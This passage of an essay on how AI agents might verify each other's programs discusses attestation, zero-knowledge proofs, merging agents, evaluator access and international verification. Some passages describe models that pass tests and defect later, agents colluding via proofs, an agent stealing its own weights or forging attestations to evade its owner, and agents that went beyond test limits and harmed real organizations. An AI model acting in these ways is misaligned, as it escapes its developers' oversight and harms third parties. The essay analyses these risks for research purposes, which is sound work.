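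API-TAIL also treats hidden instructions as an honest difference in settings, because many providers add them. That is reasonable for a customer who wants to know they are getting the right model. But an agent could run exactly the promised model with a hidden instruction to defect against strangers, and a test designed to tolerate hidden instructions is a poor way to detect it.

### Proving a property without showing the code

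These tools could reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy. With a zero-knowledge proof, the buying agent from the previous section could commit to its program and prove only that the program's limit is at most $500, without revealing the exact figure.

An enclave can do something similar for behavior. Jin and colleagues mention earlier work on attestable audits, which show that the model a user is talking to has passed a specific set of tests. The enclave can run the tests on the private model and sign the result together with the model's hash. Later, the agent attests that it is running a model with the same hash. Two agents could also load their programs into one enclave that lets each program read the other but releases only their moves. *When Agents Handle Secrets* describes a system that might serve this purpose, in which enclaves share protected memory after checking each other's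 attestations.

It is easy to check that a model has a particular fingerprint by comparing two short numbers, but checking that it will cooperate first requires a definition of cooperation. For a fund that either sends $10,000 or doesn't, a few words are enough. For a joint research project, the definition would have to specify whether an agent still counts as cooperating if it shares a result a week late or gives its partner only its second-best idea.

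The statement also has to hold for situations nobody has tried. For a short program like DupocBot, a mathematical proof can cover them all. For a large neural network, the owner can usually prove only a test result, such as cooperation in 990 of 1,000 scenarios. If the owner has to commit to the weights before the partner chooses the scenarios, the owner can't train the model on them. But a model that recognizes tests could still pass and defect later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), another survey, suggests that cryptographic tools may be better at securing the environment a model runs in than at preventing the model's own misbehavior.

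The forum post *Proof of Collusion* expects future AI systems to overcome this. It proposes that they could cooperate very widely by combining the cooperation that Löb's theorem makes possible with zero-knowledge proofs and formal verification of neural networks, and adds that this might be very bad. Zero-knowledge proofs already work for large models, though slowly, but the proposal also requires proving general facts about how such a model will behave, which no one can yet do.

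### What can change after the check

An agent can pass every check and then change. Its developer may update its weights, or the agent may save notes that affect its later decisions or read a message containing new instructions. A hash taken when the program started would not reveal any of these changes.

One remedy is to check the system again when it acts. Jin and colleagues' system produces a new attestation for every answer, and a stricter version could include the current prompt and memory in the hash. A second remedy is to make sure that no other program can act. If the only key to a bank account is inside an enclave that releases it to just one program, anyone who replaces that program loses access to the money.

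*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system, AEGIS, that checks behavior instead. It attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within the limits of its authorized job. This can catch changes in behavior that leave the code untouched, such as when a misleading message diverts the agent from its job. But if the partner learns of a forbidden action only after it happens, the betrayal may already have succeeded.

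Intervention by the agent's owner is the hardest change to rule out. A company can overrule its agent or switch it off before it delivers what it promised. The reliability of an agent's promise therefore depends on its owner's willingness to let it act, unless the agent or some outside mechanism already controls whatever was promised.

### Building a third agent together

In the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) proposed a way for AI systems to cooperate without inspecting existing agents. Two systems could build a third, designed to pursue a weighted average of their goals, and hand it all their information and assets. Each would only have to check the new system as it was built. Dai considered this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running, since both sides can watch every step and neither has had a chance to hide anything. Dai thought a whole society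 of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one this way.

A small version of the idea would work for the two charitable funds. They could jointly write a simple program and give it control of a new account. If both funds deposit their $10,000, the program sends everything to the climate charity, and each fund gets 40,000 units of value. If only one deposits, the program returns the money, both funds clean their streets, and each gets 30,000. Neither fund can gain by withholding its deposit, and neither needs to know anything about the other's AI. Showing the other fund a decoy would achieve nothing, because the jointly written program makes the decision.

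The funds still have to verify that the account runs the agreed program, that nobody kept a second password and that the deposits can't be reversed. These are the same questions as before, but about one small program instead of two complicated agents.

Merging completely requires much more. Both sides have to trust the chips and tools they build with, and understand the new system well enough to be sure it will pursue the agreed goals. If that system is a large neural network, watching it being built doesn't show what it has learned. The two sides also have to agree on how much weight each side's goals get, a bargaining problem that verification doesn't solve.

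The handover is difficult too. The new system could protect a side that transfers its assets when the other doesn't, as the funds' program does, but only if it can tell whether the other side has handed over everything. It could easily confirm a deposit of $10,000, but would have much more trouble confirming that an AI has kept no hidden money, no secret access to its old computers and no spare copy of itself. A side that kept any of these could benefit from the merger and later turn against it.

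Dai also considered other kinds of minds, which may be unable to merge. If they can modify themselves, a group of them could agree to adopt a common goal. They might need a trusted third party to verify the change, and Dai noted that the process could stall when only two groups remain, because no third party would be left.

Dai also argues in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, that an AI whose owners can shut it down or change it seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't accept the same control. If the owners keep that control after the merger, the other side has handed its assets to a system that a rival can redirect. But owners who give it up lose one of the main ways to correct an AI that goes wrong.

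## What keeps rival developers from opening their systems to each other?

In Conitzer and Oesterheld's example, two charitable funds run open-source AI because their donors insist on transparency. Leading AI developers have no such donors, and their models are valuable partly because nobody else has them. Agents from two rival companies can read each other only if both companies agree, and sometimes only if their governments do too.

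### What full inspection would give away

Anyone who can read a model's weights in full can also copy them. A model the size of Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which can be transferred in about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second. The recipient can then run the model, sell access to it or train it further without paying for the original training. The owner can't undo this, because nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy.

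An inspector who wants to know why a model behaves as it does will also ask how the company trained it. Training methods can leak even if no one takes any files, because a visiting engineer will remember them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company considers some information too commercially sensitive to publish, such as information about computing power and training, and that other safety information could help malicious actors.

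That second worry applies to any agent that makes deals. Someone who has the agent's weights can try millions of inputs on their own machines, without the owner seeing, until they find wording that makes it accept a bad offer. They can then use that wording on the deployed agent.

A rival can learn a lot even without the weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate another model's answers. Simulation makes this easier, because a partner that runs a copy of an agent before every deal also collects a record of the agent's responses, which it can use for training.

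The gains from cooperation between agents may look small compared with these losses. Suppose mutual inspection would earn a company an extra $50 million a year from its agents' deals, while the theft of its weights would cost it $5 billion. Inspection would then be worthwhile only if it raised the annual chance of theft by less than 1 percentage point.

Attackers can target outside inspectors too. One of the main inspectors is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public models at its expense, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. It believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses.

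Open-weight models avoid much of this problem because anyone can download them. Two companies that build their agents on the same open model have no weights to hide from each other unless they have trained it further. But the companies still have private instructions and data, which may determine whether an agent cooperates.

### Competition law and national security

Companies that want to open their systems to each other could run into competition law. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published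 an essay on September 12 calling for a slowdown, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day.

The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. In the essay, Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering some kinds of safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies needn't wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

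The suit concerns talk of a slowdown, and its claims are only allegations. But if public statements of agreement can bring a lawsuit, company lawyers will be wary of letting a competitor's agent read their own agent's strategy. A pricing agent's code may contain its future prices, and competition authorities have long treated the exchange of such plans between rivals as a warning sign of price-fixing. The law is right to discourage these exchanges, because two sellers whose agents read each other can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma by keeping prices high, and their customers then pay more.

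Export controls add a barrier between countries. Under long-standing US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the United States. The controls also cover hardware that a joint inspection might use. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A neutral data center that ran American and Chinese agents side by side on a large scale might need such a license. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", so the two governments would need a form of inspection that transfers very little controlled technology.

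Governments may also want to keep a model's abilities secret. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings but did not announce a pause. If a model can find weaknesses in widely used encryption, a company that gives a rival the model's weights also gives the rival that ability.

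### How deep inspection has gone so far

Leading developers came closest to inspecting each other in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misbehavior. Both worked through APIs, which accept prompts and return replies without revealing any weights. According to Techzine (2025), each company temporarily gave the other special access with relaxed safety filters. But OpenAI says it ran all its tests of Claude over a public API, with some of the safeguards outside the model relaxed. The tests covered only models that were already public, VentureBeat reported. Anthropic skipped OpenAI's o3-pro because it didn't work well with Anthropic's testing software.

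Each company therefore learned roughly what a diligent customer could have, plus how the other's models behave with fewer filters. Neither company could check what the other's models would do in situations it hadn't tested. Relations were also poor. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from using Claude because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

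Companies have shown much more to outsiders who don't compete with them than to rivals. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts of its report with and without the passages it planned to remove. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, METR (2026) read five passages that were left out of the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

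Access of this kind has exposed mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from its models automating research was very low, and found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR judged that Anthropic's evidence didn't support the conclusion, and agreed with it only because of other evidence.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of a later report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of the report,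 so they checked Anthropic's account of its models, not the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, though it removed nothing.

The deepest access so far began that month. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace and let them use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The first results appeared on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers.

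Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up its research significantly, but had not doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would have wanted the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared 16 weeks after July 15, METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by that date.

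OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

- Depending on the assessment, the groups may see saved versions of models from during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems.
- Apollo Research is placing six people inside the company for four months, to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch it.
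- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavorable.
- Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

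Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The concern about Accenture, a consulting firm that will also place evaluators inside Anthropic, is that Anthropic is paying for the work. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

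Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. A developer that simulates a rival's agent takes on the same risk, because a copy with access to real systems can cause harm outside the simulation.

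The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. According to an August 2026 report in The Next Web, it has been able since August 2 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Act allows it to request access to models, including their source code, through an API or other technical means. But the Commission must protect trade secrets, so it doesn't pass what it learns to a provider's competitors.

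In a November essay, Amodei proposes making inspection mandatory in the United States too, under a law with five principles. One would require leading developers to accept embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Amodei had argued in September that such evaluators are the key to checking any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. President Trump has rejected the industry's calls for regulation.

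None of these inspections lets one company's agent read another's. People carry them out over weeks or months to learn whether a model is dangerous. An agent deciding whether to cooperate needs to predict how a particular system, with its current instructions, will act in the next few minutes.

### Inspecting without learning too much

A trusted third party could see both systems and tell each side only what it needs to know. METR already has close to the necessary access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger from AI agents used inside companies. Each let METR see information that it wouldn't have shown the other three.

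Such a go-between would be an attractive target for thieves because it would hold several companies' secrets at once. It would also have to work much faster than METR does now, because a model certified as having cooperated in last quarter's tests may have different instructions today.

An AI inspector would be faster than a human one, and its memory could be erased afterward. The owner of the inspected system could run the inspector on a machine with no network connection, let it read the weights and instructions, then release only a yes-or-no verdict and erase everything else. The verdict can't leak the model, because it carries one bit of information, while the weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up more than a trillion bits.

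An inspector that gives only yes-or-no verdicts can still leak smaller secrets if it is asked repeatedly. Suppose a seller wants to know the most that a buying agent will pay, which is somewhere between $0 and $1,000. The seller could ask whether the limit is above $500, then whether it is above $250 or $750, depending on the first answer, and so on. Ten answers would reveal the limit to within a dollar. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance which questions the inspector will answer and how often.

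Both developers also have to trust the inspector. The owner will worry that it hides extra information in its answers, for example by varying how long it takes to respond. The partner will worry that the owner has tampered with the inspector, or that the model being inspected can fool it. Current AI systems also aren't good enough at this work. In AuditBench, the AI investigator often missed hidden behaviors, even with the best tools tested.

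A secure room lets people or programs inspect the weights where they are stored, and nothing leaves without the owner's approval. METR's work on Anthropic's equipment resembles this. This setup makes the weights much harder to copy, but visitors still remember what they learn about training methods. That may be acceptable when the visitors come from a nonprofit, but it is much less so when they work for a competitor.

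Arms control experts faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its exact radiation readings could reveal how it works. In the 1990s and 2000s, scientists from several countries developed information barriers, sealed devices that take the reading but show only a green or red light. The host has to be sure that the device doesn't leak the reading, and the inspector has to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

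The same approach could work for AI models, with a secure enclave or a cryptographic proof in place of the sealed device. But warhead inspectors can check simple physical facts, such as whether an object contains more than a certain amount of plutonium. They can also seal the warhead, which then stays as it is for years. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether a neural network will cooperate, and its owner can change its instructions in a second.

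Companies can avoid most of these difficulties by revealing less. If a company lets a small published program such as DupocBot decide one transaction, its partner can read the program without learning anything about the model that chose the program, including its weights and training methods. The company's lawyers would still have to consider what the two programs agree on.

### Verification between rival states

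Rival states trust each other even less than rival companies do, and no court has authority over them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps, the last of which is coordinating with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", and stresses that verifying their compliance would be hard. In September 2026, the United States and China took a small step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it gives neither side a way to check the other's reports.

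Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the United States and China will probably need a much larger agreement. Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland proposes that the United States pause its own AI research to signal seriousness, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume as slowly as it safely can if China refuses.

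*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with such a deal. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually use these methods to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development without exposing their secrets, but that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested by serious attempts to break them.

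Scher and colleagues were more confident about the plan they proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train models and check compliance by tracking chips and how their owners use them. Scher and colleagues judged that the plan would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it at the time, though advances in AI could weaken it. They also acknowledged that the political will was missing.

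These proposals avoid the hardest question in this field, which is what a particular neural network will do. Large numbers of chips need buildings and electricity, so inspectors can count them much as they count missiles. A government could accept such a count while refusing to show anyone its models' weights. Two states might then keep an agreement to limit training, but this wouldn't make their AI systems any more able to read each other. Chips with reliable monitoring devices could later help with attestation, if both governments decided to use them that way.

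### Could agents open up without permission?

An agent that wants to cooperate might try to get around its owner by revealing how it works to another agent. It can easily describe its instructions and intentions, but a dishonest agent can just as easily give a false description. The agent usually doesn't control better evidence, such as its weights. A language model can't list its own weights by thinking about them, just as a person can't list their own neurons. It would need access to the file that contains them, which companies guard closely.

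Even a genuine copy of the weights wouldn't be enough without an attestation or proof that this model will make the decision, and whoever runs the company's servers controls both. Several parties might therefore have to give permission:

- the developer, for the weights and any account of the training
- the customer the agent works for, for its instructions and private data
- the operator of the computers, for attestations and proofs
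- a government, if the other agent belongs to a foreign company or the model has abilities that the state wants to keep secret

An agent that could steal its own weights and forge or obtain an attestation could open itself to another agent without its owner's knowledge. Agents have already broken out of the limits set for them. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, as Amodei describes it, a large group of agents attacked systems unrelated to their task. His account doesn't mention any agent giving away its own weights.

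An agent that leaked its own system to another agent would struggle to win its trust, because the other agent would know that the developer could discover the leak and change the first agent's instructions, retrain it or shut it down. The disclosure would be convincing only if the developer couldn't step in before the agent kept its side of the deal, which means the agent would already have to be partly out of its developer's control. The leak would also give the other agent everything the developer was trying to protect, including the inputs that make the leaking agent fail.

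An owner who permits disclosure can still limit what the agent reveals. A developer could let its agents publish small programs for particular deals, attest to them, and answer an agreed list of questions about their instructions. Customers could approve the rules once rather than every exchange. This would be enough for two funds that each want to give $10,000 if the other does. But it wouldn't let either fund's AI learn what the other AI would do in a situation that nobody had written a program for.
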